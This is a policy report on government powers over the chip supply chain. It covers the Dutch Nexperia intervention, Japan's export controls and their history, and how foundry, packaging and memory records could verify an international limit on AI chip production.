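Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics, not AI chips. In September 2025 the Dutch government used an emergency law from 1952 to give itself a veto over the company's decisions. Unlike an export licence, the order covered what Nexperia did with its own factories, patents and staff. The case gives some idea of how quickly a government can take direct power over a chip company and what harm can follow.

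### A European company with plants in Asia

Nexperia was once part of NXP, the chip company that grew out of Philips. Chinese investors bought it in 2017, and the Chinese electronics group Wingtech acquired a majority in December 2019, according to the timeline in economic affairs minister Karremans's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025).

Plants in Germany and Britain make most of Nexperia's wafers. Plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines then cut them into chips, package them and test them. Before the dispute, about 70% of shipments came from one plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

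European governments already had doubts about Nexperia's ownership. Britain had forced the company to sell a wafer plant in Newport, and Germany had excluded it from subsidies. From late 2023 the company and the Dutch ministry discussed how to reduce the security concerns.

### From the first reports to the suspension

The main events took place over about two months in 2025:

- **18 September:** The ministry received the first reports that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving money, technology and patents to a foreign company he controlled. It also learned of advanced plans to close or shrink Nexperia's European sites.
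- **25 September:** Karremans decided in principle to intervene.
- **30 September:** He issued the order in secret. The ministry appointed inspectors the same day, as the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Aanwijzingsbesluit toezichthoudende ambtenaren Wet beschikbaarheid goederen* (2025) records.
- **1 October:** Several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, to investigate the company. The court provisionally suspended Zhang that day or the next (official accounts differ).
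- **4 October:** China imposed an export control on Nexperia's Chinese sites.
- **7 October:** After a hearing, the court kept Zhang suspended. It also appointed a director with a casting vote and put all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator.
- **12 October:** The intervention became public.
- **19 November:** Karremans suspended the order.

The order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, business operations or personnel for a year, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention*. The minister could block or reverse decisions that might harm the company, its future as a European business or Europe's supply of chips, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). Normal production could continue.

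The court, not the minister, took away Wingtech's voting rights. The court's measures were still in force after the minister suspended the order, so Dow Jones had to correct its report on the suspension, Calatayud and Kirby's *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner* (2025).

The government describes the order and the court case as legally separate, but in practice each reinforced the other. The order reached Nexperia's foreign plants only through the head office's authority over them, so it depended on a cooperative board. Karremans acknowledged this in written answers to a member of parliament (Oualhadj and Karremans, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2025). This was partly why the Dutch state joined the court case and supported the directors' requests.

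### China's export control

China's measure, often called an export ban, formally required a licence for deliveries from Nexperia's Chinese sites, according to a letter of 19 November from the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). Companies did not know how to get licences or how long they would take. Nexperia's customers ran short of chips, and some had to stop production. By late October, Dutch legislators were asking about looming shortages at European carmakers, in questions published by the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2025).

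The United States also helped solve the problem. On 1 November the White House revealed that it had discussed restoring the deliveries with China, and China began to let companies apply for exemptions. Karremans said he suspended the order because China seemed to be granting permits, a suspension would help the talks, and the court's measures still protected the company. Nexperia still had to tell him if it moved production equipment or knowledge between its sites. In December he said the government was keeping the order in reserve.

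### A divided company

The suspension did not reunite Nexperia's Chinese operations with the rest of the group. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a formal investigation, saying the split had severely disrupted production, according to Just Auto's *Dutch court orders Nexperia probe*. The Chinese arm began looking for other sources of wafers in late 2025 and has since rebuilt much of its supply chain. Nexperia has added capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. Deliveries were scarce for months, and Nexperia was not offering customers more each week until July 2026, according to *Nexperia fährt Chip-Produktion wieder hoch* (2026).

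That month the two governments agreed to create favourable conditions for talks between the companies, according to China's commerce ministry (Wang, 2026, *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss*). Instead, the companies escalated their litigation. Wingtech is seeking 8 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion) from Nexperia and others (China Daily, 2026, *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*). A Chinese court has frozen up to 2.14 billion yuan of assets in a case brought by Wingtech (AsiaOne, 2026, *Chinese court freezes $381m of Nexperia assets in Wingtech case*). Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants for allegedly building a competing supply chain in China (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*).

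On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia's business and to withdraw two claims in China. One was for all of Nexperia's shares, free of charge, if the Dutch court did not call off its investigation. The penalties could reach €300 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China.

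The court-appointed officials may now look for investors to take a majority or minority stake, but say they have not decided to reduce Wingtech's ownership. They say Wingtech now controls the Chinese subsidiaries. More than a year after the Dutch intervention, Dutch institutions control the head office but not the plant that was the company's most important packaging site.

### What the Goods Availability Act allows

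The Dutch parliament passed the Goods Availability Act early in the Cold War, and no minister had used it before the Nexperia case, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Its original text, Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952), defines goods as property of any kind, including intangible property. It can therefore cover patents as well as machines. A minister can order whoever owns or holds a good to do any of the following:

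- make no changes to the good, its location or its use without written permission;
- make changes that the minister prescribes;
- not consume or process the good without permission;
- maintain it properly.

The order can apply to goods abroad. The state must compensate holders for any damage the order causes. Officials who check compliance can demand records and enter business premises, with police help if necessary.

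The 1952 version of the law allowed such orders in war, under the threat of war or in related extraordinary circumstances. The present version is broader and allows an order if the minister considers it necessary to keep goods available in preparation for emergencies. When legislators asked which emergency applied to Nexperia, Karremans replied that a serious threat to economic security could count. He said the emergency had to be conceivable, but did not have to be specific or expected (Verouden, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2025). He argued that Europe would depend entirely on other countries for these chips if Nexperia's European production disappeared, and that the COVID-19 pandemic had shown how much damage a supply disruption could do.

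### Whether the Act could enforce a compute limit

On Karremans's reading, AI could easily meet the emergency requirement. A minister might argue, for example, that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks that cut off essential supplies. The requirement that the order keep goods available would be harder to meet, because a compute limit is meant to stop certain goods from being made or delivered.

If TSMC exceeded an agreed quota, the minister could try to withhold an EUV machine from it by forbidding ASML to move the machine without permission. The Act's wording allows such an order, but the minister would have to claim that the Netherlands or Europe needed to keep the machine for an emergency. No Dutch chip plant could use it, so the claim would look like a pretext. Dutch administrative law forbids officials to use a power for a purpose other than the one it was given for. An order to refuse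 a customer because its AI was dangerous would probably fail for the same reason.

The power to forbid processing could in principle stop a production line, but its purpose is to save scarce goods for later. It might justify rationing if making AI chips used up materials that hospitals or carmakers needed. That justification would rest on the shortage rather than on AI safety, so it would no longer apply once the shortage ended.

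The Act also seems a poor basis for ordering ASML to disable machines remotely, because TSMC holds the machines in its plants and disabling them would make them less available.

A better use of the law would be to stop ASML from moving its production or technology out of the Netherlands to escape a compute limit. That would closely resemble the Nexperia case, and the government could inspect ASML's records to check compliance. International inspectors might be able to take part, because the law's 1952 text lets officials bring other people with them. But the text also requires everyone who enters to keep what they learn secret, so the inspectors could not report their findings unless the law changed.

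Compensation could also be expensive. At ASML's recent record level of sales, an order blocking a tenth of them would affect more than €1 billion of business a quarter. To withhold machines, the Netherlands would do better to use its export licences, which already cover them.

### The government and its critics

Karremans mainly argued that Europe would soon have lost Nexperia's wafer production if he had not acted. As long as Europe made the wafers and Asia packaged them, each side needed the other. He said he had acted without instructions from any other country, and that the Act was the only suitable and proportionate measure his ministry had found. The court's provisional view gives him some support, because the court found well-founded reasons to doubt how Nexperia was being run, including a conflict of interest on Zhang's part. But the ministry has refused to publish the legal advice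 behind the order, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether a milder measure would have worked.

Wingtech says the Dutch side has discriminated against Chinese investors, and it called the officials' recent restructuring proposal "expropriation". The officials deny trying to expropriate Wingtech. The word "expropriation" does not fit the minister's order, which left Wingtech its shares and was in force for only 50 days. It fits the court's measures better, because they have kept Wingtech from controlling Nexperia for over a year and could lead to the sale of a majority stake. Wingtech's share price fell by more than 70% in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

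Beijing claimed that the Netherlands had invoked the Act unlawfully. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) addresses this accusation. Karremans replied to such criticism that the order was about one executive's conduct, not China. He admitted that his ministry had known in advance that the order would be sensitive in Beijing, but would not say in detail how it had weighed the possible consequences.

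Dutch legislators criticised the order, and some asked what precedent it set for other multinationals in the Netherlands. Oualhadj, of the liberal party D66, asked how a measure meant to protect supplies had led to new weaknesses in them, and why Karremans had kept it in force after the court suspended Zhang. Karremans answered that the court protects the company's interests, while the order protected the public's. The distinction is fair, but he had also cited the court's measures as a reason it was safe to suspend the order.

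A motion from the December 2025 debate, Grinwis's *Motie van het lid Grinwis c.s* (2025), argued that the Netherlands might need more policy tools because it depends on companies that do not always act in the public interest.

### How fast each side acted

The Dutch government issued a binding order 12 days after the first reports, because it could use an existing law and needed no vote in parliament. Taiwan, by comparison, has been preparing its controls on AI chips for at least six months. The Dutch ministry also had unusual advantages, since it had been talking to Nexperia for almost two years and some of the company's directors wanted Zhang removed. Directors at ASML or TSMC would be much less likely to welcome an order that reduced their company's sales.

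The order was also relatively easy to obey, since it mainly required Nexperia to leave things as they were. It is good evidence that a government can quickly stop a company from moving assets, but weak evidence that it could make a company produce less.

China responded within four days of the order. The order could have lasted a year, but Karremans suspended it 46 days after China's response. Much of the harm fell on carmakers and other customers that had no part in the dispute. Supplies were still recovering in July 2026, and the company remains divided.

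China's response was so effective because most of Nexperia's chips passed through one Chinese plant. China has no comparable leverage over ASML or TSMC, though it could restrict some raw materials. The United States does have such leverage over ASML, which has a factory in San Diego. If the United States opposed a compute limit, it could harm the Netherlands about as quickly as China did.

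## Japan's licensing of chip equipment and materials

Unlike the Netherlands, Japan has restricted sales of chipmaking materials to a friendly country. In July 2019 it began requiring a separate licence for each sale to South Korea of three materials that Korean chip and display makers needed, and it lifted the last of these restrictions in 2023. A clause in Japanese law on carrying out international agreements could also let the government apply a compute limit to exports without a new statute.

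### What chipmakers buy from Japan

Japanese companies dominate several small markets that the rest of the chip industry depends on. The shares below are rough industry estimates from the mid-2020s.

| Product | What it does | Main Japanese makers | Japanese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coater-developers | Spread a light-sensitive coating on the wafer and develop the pattern after exposure | Tokyo Electron, Screen | About 90%, and nearly all of those for EUV |
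| Photoresist | The light-sensitive coating itself | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm | About 90% |
| EUV mask inspection | Uses EUV light to find defects in the mask, the template for a circuit pattern | Lasertec | Close to 100% |
| Lithography machines | Print the pattern | Nikon, Canon | About a third of machines, but less than 10% of sales by value |

Each EUV machine works with a coater-developer connected to it, so Japan could delay a new production line by refusing to license the coater-developer, even if the Netherlands had licensed the ASML machine. Nikon is far weaker than ASML, but it is the only other established maker of immersion machines. If the Netherlands refused to license an ASML immersion machine, the buyer could try Nikon unless Japan refused too.

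### Permission and approval

Japan's main export control law is the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. The English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act* (1949), provides for two kinds of export licence, both from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI):

- **Permission.** Article 48(1) requires it for listed goods whose export to certain places could interfere with international peace and security. Controls on chip equipment and materials use this article.
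- **Approval.** Article 48(3) lets METI require it for particular goods, destinations or transactions so that Japan can "faithfully perform its obligations under a treaty or other international agreement". The article also allows this for other purposes, including support for international peace efforts.

The second power fits a compute limit well because METI would not have to treat the buyer as a threat. It would need only an agreement that Japan had concluded and a restriction necessary to carry it out. A non-binding joint declaration might not be enough, although METI could then try to rely on the reference to peace efforts. METI's *Cabinet Order to Partially Amend the Foreign Exchange Order* (2025) lists carrying out treaties as one of three purposes of Japan's export controls.

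Approvals would give companies more protection than permissions do. Japanese administrative law normally requires officials to set criteria for their decisions and explain refusals. The Act exempts security permissions, but not approvals, from these rules, so Tokyo Electron could demand reasons if METI refused to approve the shipment of a machine to TSMC.

The Act may also cover maintenance work that Dutch controls miss. Under Article 25, the government can require permission for services to foreign customers if unrestricted services would prevent Japan from meeting its treaty obligations. The Act's definition of a service includes labour, so this rule could cover a Japanese engineer who repairs a machine in Taiwan without bringing any parts. It might not cover engineers at Tokyo Electron's foreign subsidiaries.

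METI can ask exporters and related companies for reports on their transactions, and its officials can enter factories, inspect records and question people. The Act does not give these powers to foreign inspectors. It lets ministers share information with foreign authorities that screen investments, but that provision does not cover exports. An agreement would probably need a new legal basis for sending delivery records to an international body.

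Japan's penalties are heavier than Taiwan's. Exporting without a security permission can bring up to seven years in prison and a fine of 20 million yen (roughly $130,000) or five times the value of the goods, whichever is higher. For goods closely linked to weapons of mass destruction, the maximum prison term is ten years. Exporting without a treaty approval carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to five times the goods' value. METI can also ban an offender from exporting, for up to three years in security cases and normally one year in others. A ban would be much worse than a fine for a company like Tokyo Electron, which sells most of its machines abroad.

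In an emergency, METI can stop shipments of any item, or to any destination, for up to a month. But the Act does not let it limit what a Japanese plant makes. Rapidus, a state-backed foundry in Hokkaido developing 2-nanometre chips, can buy Japanese machines without an export licence.

### Catch-all controls since October 2025

Japan widened its catch-all controls on 9 October 2025, mainly because Japanese machine tools and electronic parts had turned up in weapons used against Ukraine. Exporters of certain unlisted goods, including integrated circuits, must now apply for a licence if they know the goods are for conventional weapons or if the buyer's background raises that concern.

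These duties do not apply to exports to Group A, a set of 27 trusted countries that includes the United States, South Korea and the Netherlands. But METI can now notify an exporter that it needs a licence even for a Group A destination (Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, 2025). METI wants this power mainly to stop goods from reaching Russia and other countries through trusted ones. Like most catch-all controls, the power depends on a risk of military use.

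Taiwan is not in Group A, according to METI's *Update on Japan's Export Controls* (2025). This is probably because Group A is for countries that belong to the international export control regimes, which Taiwan cannot join. Because Taiwan is outside Group A, exporters already have to make more checks on sales to TSMC than to Samsung.

METI also publishes an End User List, which had 835 names from 15 countries and regions after METI's *Review of the End User List* (2025). An exporter must apply for a licence to supply a listed buyer unless the goods clearly will not be used for weapons. Listing does not in itself ban exports to that buyer.

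These checks depend on exporters classifying their own goods correctly. METI describes one violation in which a company exported controlled goods because it trusted the manufacturer's certificate that they were not controlled. According to METI figures cited by TIMEWELL, which sells classification software, classification errors caused 52% of violations in fiscal 2024.

### The Toshiba Machine affair

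Japan's most notorious export control failure also involved a false description. During the Cold War, Japan belonged to COCOM, a group of Western-aligned countries that agreed on which goods to keep from communist states but left licensing and enforcement to each member.

Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba, supplied a Leningrad shipyard with milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. The Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the computer controls. COCOM rules prohibited the sale, so Toshiba Machine described the machines in its export application as a simpler model, and Japan's trade ministry accepted the description.

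A man who had worked for a trading company involved in the deal reported it to COCOM in 1985. Toshiba Machine denied the story when the ministry asked, and the ministry did not pursue it seriously until the United States pressed the ministry in 1987. By then it was too late to prosecute anyone for exporting the machines. Prosecutors charged two employees over later shipments of parts and software, and the court gave them suspended sentences. It fined the company 2 million yen, about $16,000, although the deal had been worth about $17 million.

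The United States punished Toshiba Machine much more harshly, banning imports from the company for three years. The parent company's chairman and president resigned. It is still disputed how much the machines helped the Soviet navy, whose submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

Japan amended the Act in 1987, raising the maximum prison term from three years to five and the longest export ban from one year to three. The ministry hired more licensing staff, and in 1989 Japan set up CISTEC, a centre that helps companies with export controls. These changes made violations riskier, but officials still depended on the exporter's description of the goods. TSMC had a similar problem when it made dies for Sophgo four decades later. A compute agreement would need inspectors who could check some of the machines against their paperwork.

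### The 2019 restrictions on South Korea

On 1 July 2019 Japan announced tighter controls on exports to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide. They took effect three days later (Dumas, 2021, *Japan-South Korea's Rivalry*). Chipmakers use hydrogen fluoride to etch and clean wafers, while fluorinated polyimide is used mainly in flexible displays. Exporters already needed a licence for all three, but a single bulk licence could cover many shipments. The new rules made them apply for a licence for each contract and give details of the product and its end user. In late August Japan also removed South Korea from its list of trusted countries.

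The Japanese government cited national security, and METI said it had found "inappropriate cases" in South Korea's handling of the materials. But the two countries were also in a dispute over Korean court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate victims of wartime forced labour. Yoshihide Suga, then the government's chief spokesperson, mentioned South Korea's failure to resolve that dispute when he explained the controls, but denied that they were retaliation (South China Morning Post). His denial is not very convincing, particularly given how the restrictions ended.

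South Korea seemed very vulnerable to Japan's export restrictions. In the first five months of 2019 it bought 94% of its fluorinated polyimide, 92% of its photoresist and 44% of its hydrogen fluoride from Japan, according to CGTN's *What materials Tokyo put on export restriction list to S. Korea?* (2019). Customs data for 2018 show lower shares: 21%, 88% and 32%. The difference is largest for polyimide, probably because the customs category includes many products that Japan did not restrict.

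#### The effect on trade

Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea fell immediately, to 479 tons in July 2019, 83.7% less than in June (The Japan Times, 2019). The most careful study of the longer-term effect is Makioka and Zhang's *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (2024). They compared the restricted trade with Japan's exports of the same chemicals to other countries and of similar chemicals to South Korea. They repeated the calculation 1,000 times for products or countries that the controls did not target, to see how often a change as large as the one in the restricted trade would appear by chance.

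The effects on the three materials were very different:

- **Hydrogen fluoride.** The value of Japan's exports to South Korea fell by an estimated 96.8% in the third quarter of 2019 and was still low in 2021. But South Korea's total imports barely changed, because it bought more from the United States and Taiwan.
- **Photoresist.** Exports from Japan did not clearly fall. The controls covered only the most advanced types, including those for EUV lithography, which made up less than 1% of the customs category by weight. In December 2019 Japan again allowed three-year bulk licences for some photoresist (Shilov (2019), in *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea*).
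- **Fluorinated polyimide.** There was no noticeable effect, probably because most products in the category were exempt.

South Korea also found another source of EUV photoresist. In the third quarter of 2019, its photoresist imports from Belgium were worth about ten times what they would otherwise have been. Most of the increase came from higher prices per kilogram, which suggests that Korean companies had switched from cheap resist to EUV resist. Samsung reportedly bought it from a Belgian joint venture of the Japanese company JSR. Japan's export licensing did not cover the venture's plant in Belgium, so a Japanese company could still supply Samsung.

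#### The effect on production

There is no good evidence that the controls seriously reduced South Korea's chip production. The quantity of its chip exports fell relative to its other exports in the last quarter of 2019, but the world memory market was in a slump at the time, and Makioka and Zhang call the result inconclusive.

They also estimate that South Korea's imports of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and Germany fell by more than 97% in the third quarter of 2019. They suggest that chipmakers may have delayed buying machines because they were unsure of getting the chemicals. The slump could also explain much of the fall, because memory makers tend to postpone buying machines when prices are low.

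The controls encouraged South Korea to make more of the materials itself. In August 2019 its government chose 100 strategic products, including the three materials, and promised 7.8 trillion won over seven years to support them. The Korean company Soulbrain had the technology to mass-produce very pure hydrogen fluoride by January 2020, and Samsung was using Korean hydrogen fluoride in some of its production by September. Investment by four Korean chemical companies roughly tripled between 2019 and 2020.

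Japanese suppliers lost business at home. The combined sales of four parent companies in Japan fell by 2.6%, 2.3% and 10.3% in successive years, about 15% in total. Meanwhile, average sales at their South Korean subsidiaries were 55.7% higher in 2019–2021 than in the previous three years. Makioka and Zhang warn that these company figures are only suggestive. The Korean industry was growing anyway, and ETNews reported that its imports of Japanese photoresist and polyimide rose in 2020.

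#### The WTO complaint and the end of the restrictions

South Korea complained to the World Trade Organization in September 2019, paused the case that November while the two governments talked, and resumed it in June 2020. The WTO agreed in July to set up a panel, but the panel never ruled, so it is still unclear whether Japan could have justified the controls under the WTO's national security exception.

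The restrictions ended when the political dispute eased. In March 2023 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, proposed that a Korean foundation compensate the forced labour victims. Ten days later, as Yoon met Japan's prime minister in Tokyo, METI announced it would lift the controls on the three materials, and South Korea withdrew its WTO complaint. Japan put South Korea back on its list of trusted countries that July. METI's official reason was that South Korea had improved its export controls.

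#### Whether materials could enforce a compute limit

The 2019 case shows that Japan can quickly tighten controls on exports to a friendly country's chipmakers without new legislation. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if Japan cut them off entirely, because Japan never announced an embargo and began approving some shipments within about five weeks. Stopping all EUV photoresist would have been far more disruptive.

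Restricting materials also takes effect sooner than restricting machines. A lithography machine can run for decades, but a plant constantly uses up photoresist, which typically keeps for only six months to a year. If a foundry had three months' supply, a complete halt in exports could begin to affect production within a few months. The foundry would also have to test any substitute before using it.

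Withholding photoresist would also affect phone processors, so it would be as imprecise as withholding ASML's machines. Materials are also easier to replace than EUV machines, as South Korea's hydrogen fluoride purchases showed. An agreement would work better if the United States, Taiwan and Belgium restricted their exports too.

Production outside Japan would be the hardest gap to close. Japanese companies make some chip materials in South Korea, Taiwan, Europe and the United States, and the 2019 controls encouraged them to invest in South Korea. The government may be able to influence JSR through the state-backed fund that bought it in 2024, but it would be doing so as an investor rather than under export law.

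### The 2023 equipment list

In July 2023 Japan added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its export control list. Eleven are for depositing thin layers, four for lithography and related steps, three for cleaning, three for etching, one for heat treatment and one for inspection. The rules do not name China, although Park writes that the United States had persuaded Japan to restrict exports after Chinese purchases surged. Some Japanese officials and executives worried that the restrictions would provoke China and hurt companies that relied on Chinese customers.

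The list does not name a target, so it also covers exports to friendly countries. Exporters can use simpler bulk licences for 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, but need individual licences for China. METI could therefore apply the 2019 method to machines. If it had a suitable legal reason, it could require individual licences for exports to TSMC or Samsung without adding equipment to the list.

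The controls did not reduce overall sales to China at first. By December 2023, Tokyo Electron had found their effect smaller than expected, as Chinese companies bought older types of equipment (Fortune, 2023). China's share of the company's revenue rose from about a quarter before the controls to more than 40% in fiscal 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. From 2020 to 2025, China imported more than $42 billion of chipmaking equipment from Japan, compared with about $35 billion from the Netherlands.

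The five largest Japanese chip equipment makers' combined sales to China fell by 10% in the year to March 2026, their first ever decline, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in Global Times' *Japanese chip equipment sales to China fall 10%, as curbs 'backfire'* (2026). Sales to China fell by nearly 20% at Tokyo Electron, Screen and Kokusai, which make wafer-processing machines (TrendForce). Nikkei attributed the overall decline to Beijing's support for Chinese toolmakers. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times, a state newspaper, blame Japan's controls, which they say helped those toolmakers. They may be partly right, but China had been trying to replace foreign machines for years before the controls began in 2023.

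The list of advanced machines did not limit the total number of machines sold, so Chinese chipmakers could keep expanding with equipment just outside the list. An agreement meant to limit capacity would also need to count older machines, especially those that can help make AI chips.

### The MATCH Act and Chinese pressure in 2026

The MATCH Act targets both Japan and the Netherlands, but by early December 2026 the Japanese government did not seem to have made a public statement like the Dutch one. The United States made a similar threat in July 2024, when it considered extending its own rules to allied equipment if companies such as Tokyo Electron kept supplying China. Tokyo Electron's shares fell by almost 7.5%. Japan and the Netherlands objected, and the United States exempted their companies from the next round of restrictions, according to TIMEWELL.

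Japan has a lot to lose from the bill. Tokyo Electron expected about 35% of its revenue to come from China in the fiscal year to March 2026, a much larger share than ASML's. Japan also has fewer partners in this dispute than the Netherlands, whose trade minister planned to ask other EU governments for support on 30 November (Xinhua's *Roundup*, 2026). Japan does not belong to a comparable trade bloc.

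Japan's relations with China were already poor. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China attacked Taiwan. In June 2026 China banned exports of goods with military uses to 20 Japanese organisations and put another 20 on a watch list (Hsiao, 2026, *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists*). Its stated reason was Japan's "re-militarization" and nuclear ambitions, according to *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (China Daily, 2026), so the restrictions were not openly a response to chip controls.

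In September China also began requiring importers of Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical used to form thin layers on wafers, to pay deposits of up to 99.2% (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026, *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*). The measure is provisional while China investigates whether Japanese companies, including Shin-Etsu, have sold the chemical too cheaply. Japan is the leading producer of the very pure kind that chipmakers need. China's willingness to make it much more expensive suggests that Beijing thinks its chipmakers can find enough elsewhere, or is prepared to let them pay more.

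## What production records can verify

Export licences let a government stop a shipment, but a compute limit also requires someone to know how many AI chips the plants made and where the chips went. Chipmakers already record most of this to run their factories and bill their customers. These records could support a production quota reasonably well. A strict limit on cluster size is much harder to check, because the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100s is less than half of what one wafer yields.

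### The records at each firm

| Record | Who holds it | What it would show an inspector | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts | Foundry | How many wafers of each product entered production | Customers' sales plans, the foundry's spare capacity |
| Mask sets | Foundry | Which designs the plant can print | Products that a customer has not announced |
| Design files | Chip designer, foundry | Whether a chip has the circuits of an AI processor, and how fast it should run | The designer's most valuable work |
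| Yields | Foundry, testing company | How many usable dies came from each wafer | The quality of the foundry's process, the cost of each chip |
| Packaging slots | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | How many dies and memory stacks went into accelerators | Which rivals have secured scarce capacity |
| Memory deliveries | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | How many stacks went to each packaging plant | Prices and the size of customers' orders |
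| Machine logs | Foundry, sometimes the toolmaker | How many wafers each machine processed, and when | The settings that make the process work |

Mask sets are useful for verification because there are relatively few of them. An advanced design needs dozens of masks, one or more for each layer of the chip, and a full set costs millions of dollars. A plant cannot print a design without the masks for it, so a register of mask sets would list every design the plant can print.

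Machine logs are probably the best check on the other records. A wafer goes through many hundreds of steps on machines from several manufacturers. To hide a batch, a foundry would have to alter all those logs consistently, or run the batch under another product's name and hope that nobody compared the batch with the masks.

Inspectors would need to see only part of these files. They could count dies from the number of wafers, the area of each die and the number that passed testing. They could ask how many wafers a machine processed without asking for its settings. But they may need design files to identify AI chips.

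*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates inspections of chip plants as highly feasible in less than a year. That estimate covers technical and operational feasibility. Changing the secrecy laws in Taiwan and South Korea could take longer.

### From wafers to accelerators

The usual estimate of how many whole dies fit on a round wafer is:

dies per wafer = π × (d ÷ 2)² ÷ S − π × d ÷ √(2 × S)

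Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. The H200's logic die measures 814 square millimetres, so a 300-millimetre wafer holds 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 dies. Epoch AI, which estimates chip production from public data, assumes that the outer 3 millimetres of the wafer are unusable. That would lower the figure to about 60.

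Many of these dies have defects. Epoch puts typical yields for advanced processes at 50–85%, with lower yields for larger dies. Packaging causes further losses, because a failed package ruins the die and the memory in it. For chips like the H200, Epoch puts the packaging yield at 95–99%. With a die yield of 70% and a packaging yield of 97%, a wafer with 63 dies gives about 43 accelerators (63 × 0.70 × 0.97).

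Epoch estimates that in the last quarter of 2025 TSMC shipped 576,000 wafers, or 192,000 a month, from its 5-nanometre family, which includes the H200's process. If three plants shared the work equally, each made 64,000 wafers a month. In that case, 0.1% of one plant's monthly output would be 64 wafers, enough for about 2,700 accelerators.

A plant that lost track of one wafer in a thousand could thus supply about 2,700 accelerators a month, roughly 170 times the MIRI draft's threshold. Those accelerators could reach the draft's ceiling for a new training run in about 11 days. They would also exceed the licensing thresholds of two looser proposals listed by Koopmanschap and Barten, which correspond to roughly 50 and 500 H100s. After a year, the missing wafers would have yielded about 33,000 accelerators, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

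Nvidia's more recent B300 joins two dies of about the same size. At the same die yield, the 64 wafers would give about 2,800 good dies, or 1,400 pairs. The B300 also needs more complicated packaging, and if 93% of the packages work, about 1,300 accelerators remain. Each performs roughly 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so together they equal about 3,000 H100s. That is about half as many accelerators as in the H200 example but more combined computing power, a difference that a quota on the number of units would not account for.

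### Checking wafers against memory and packaging

Yield is the largest source of error in these estimates. Suppose a foundry processes 1,000 wafers holding 63,000 H200 dies. An inspector who knows only that the yield is between 50% and 85% can conclude that the foundry made between 31,500 and 53,550 good dies. A foundry with a true yield of 85% could claim 50% and hide about 22,000 good dies.

Memory records reduce the uncertainty in the number of accelerators produced from about 26% either way to about 2%. Each H200 uses six memory stacks, so a packaging plant that used 264,600 stacks assembled 44,100 packages. At a packaging yield of 95–99%, it finished between 41,900 and 43,700 accelerators. Turning the 22,000 hidden dies into H200s would take another 132,000 stacks. To conceal this, the foundry, the packaging company and a memory maker in another country would all have to falsify their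 records in matching ways.

Memory and packaging are also better places to count because AI chips use most of the supply. The four largest American AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and TSMC's advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic production, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*. Apple alone probably uses more of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers than all four together. A foundry that mislabelled 1% of its advanced wafers as phone chips could increase AI chip production by nearly a tenth. A packaging plant would find it harder to hide AI chips among its other work because it has far less of it.

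Any comparison of chip production with sales has to allow for the delay between them. Epoch assumes that a logic wafer is ready about ten weeks before the finished accelerator is sold, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. Companies also keep stocks. Nvidia had around 700,000 H200s in inventory at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report that Epoch cites. An inspector who compared only production and sales would have counted those chips as missing, so the records need to include the stocks held at each step.

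Even after these checks, the number of accelerators made from the 1,000 wafers is uncertain by about 1,800, more than a hundred times the 16-chip threshold. Inspectors could reduce this uncertainty further by using test results for each die instead of an average yield, and by counting finished accelerators one by one.

Discarded dies would then be the main weak point. Nvidia sells the H200 with 132 of its 144 processor blocks switched on, so a die with a few defects is still usable. A die with 131 working blocks would fail this standard but could do nearly as much work. Inspectors would have to watch the plant destroy its rejects, or at least check a sample of them.

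### Registries and location checks

A finished accelerator can carry its own serial number, so from that point inspectors can track individual chips instead of estimating totals. A registry would record each chip's owner and location, and its first entries would come from the packaging plant's output. Without the plant's count, a company could leave some chips off the registry.

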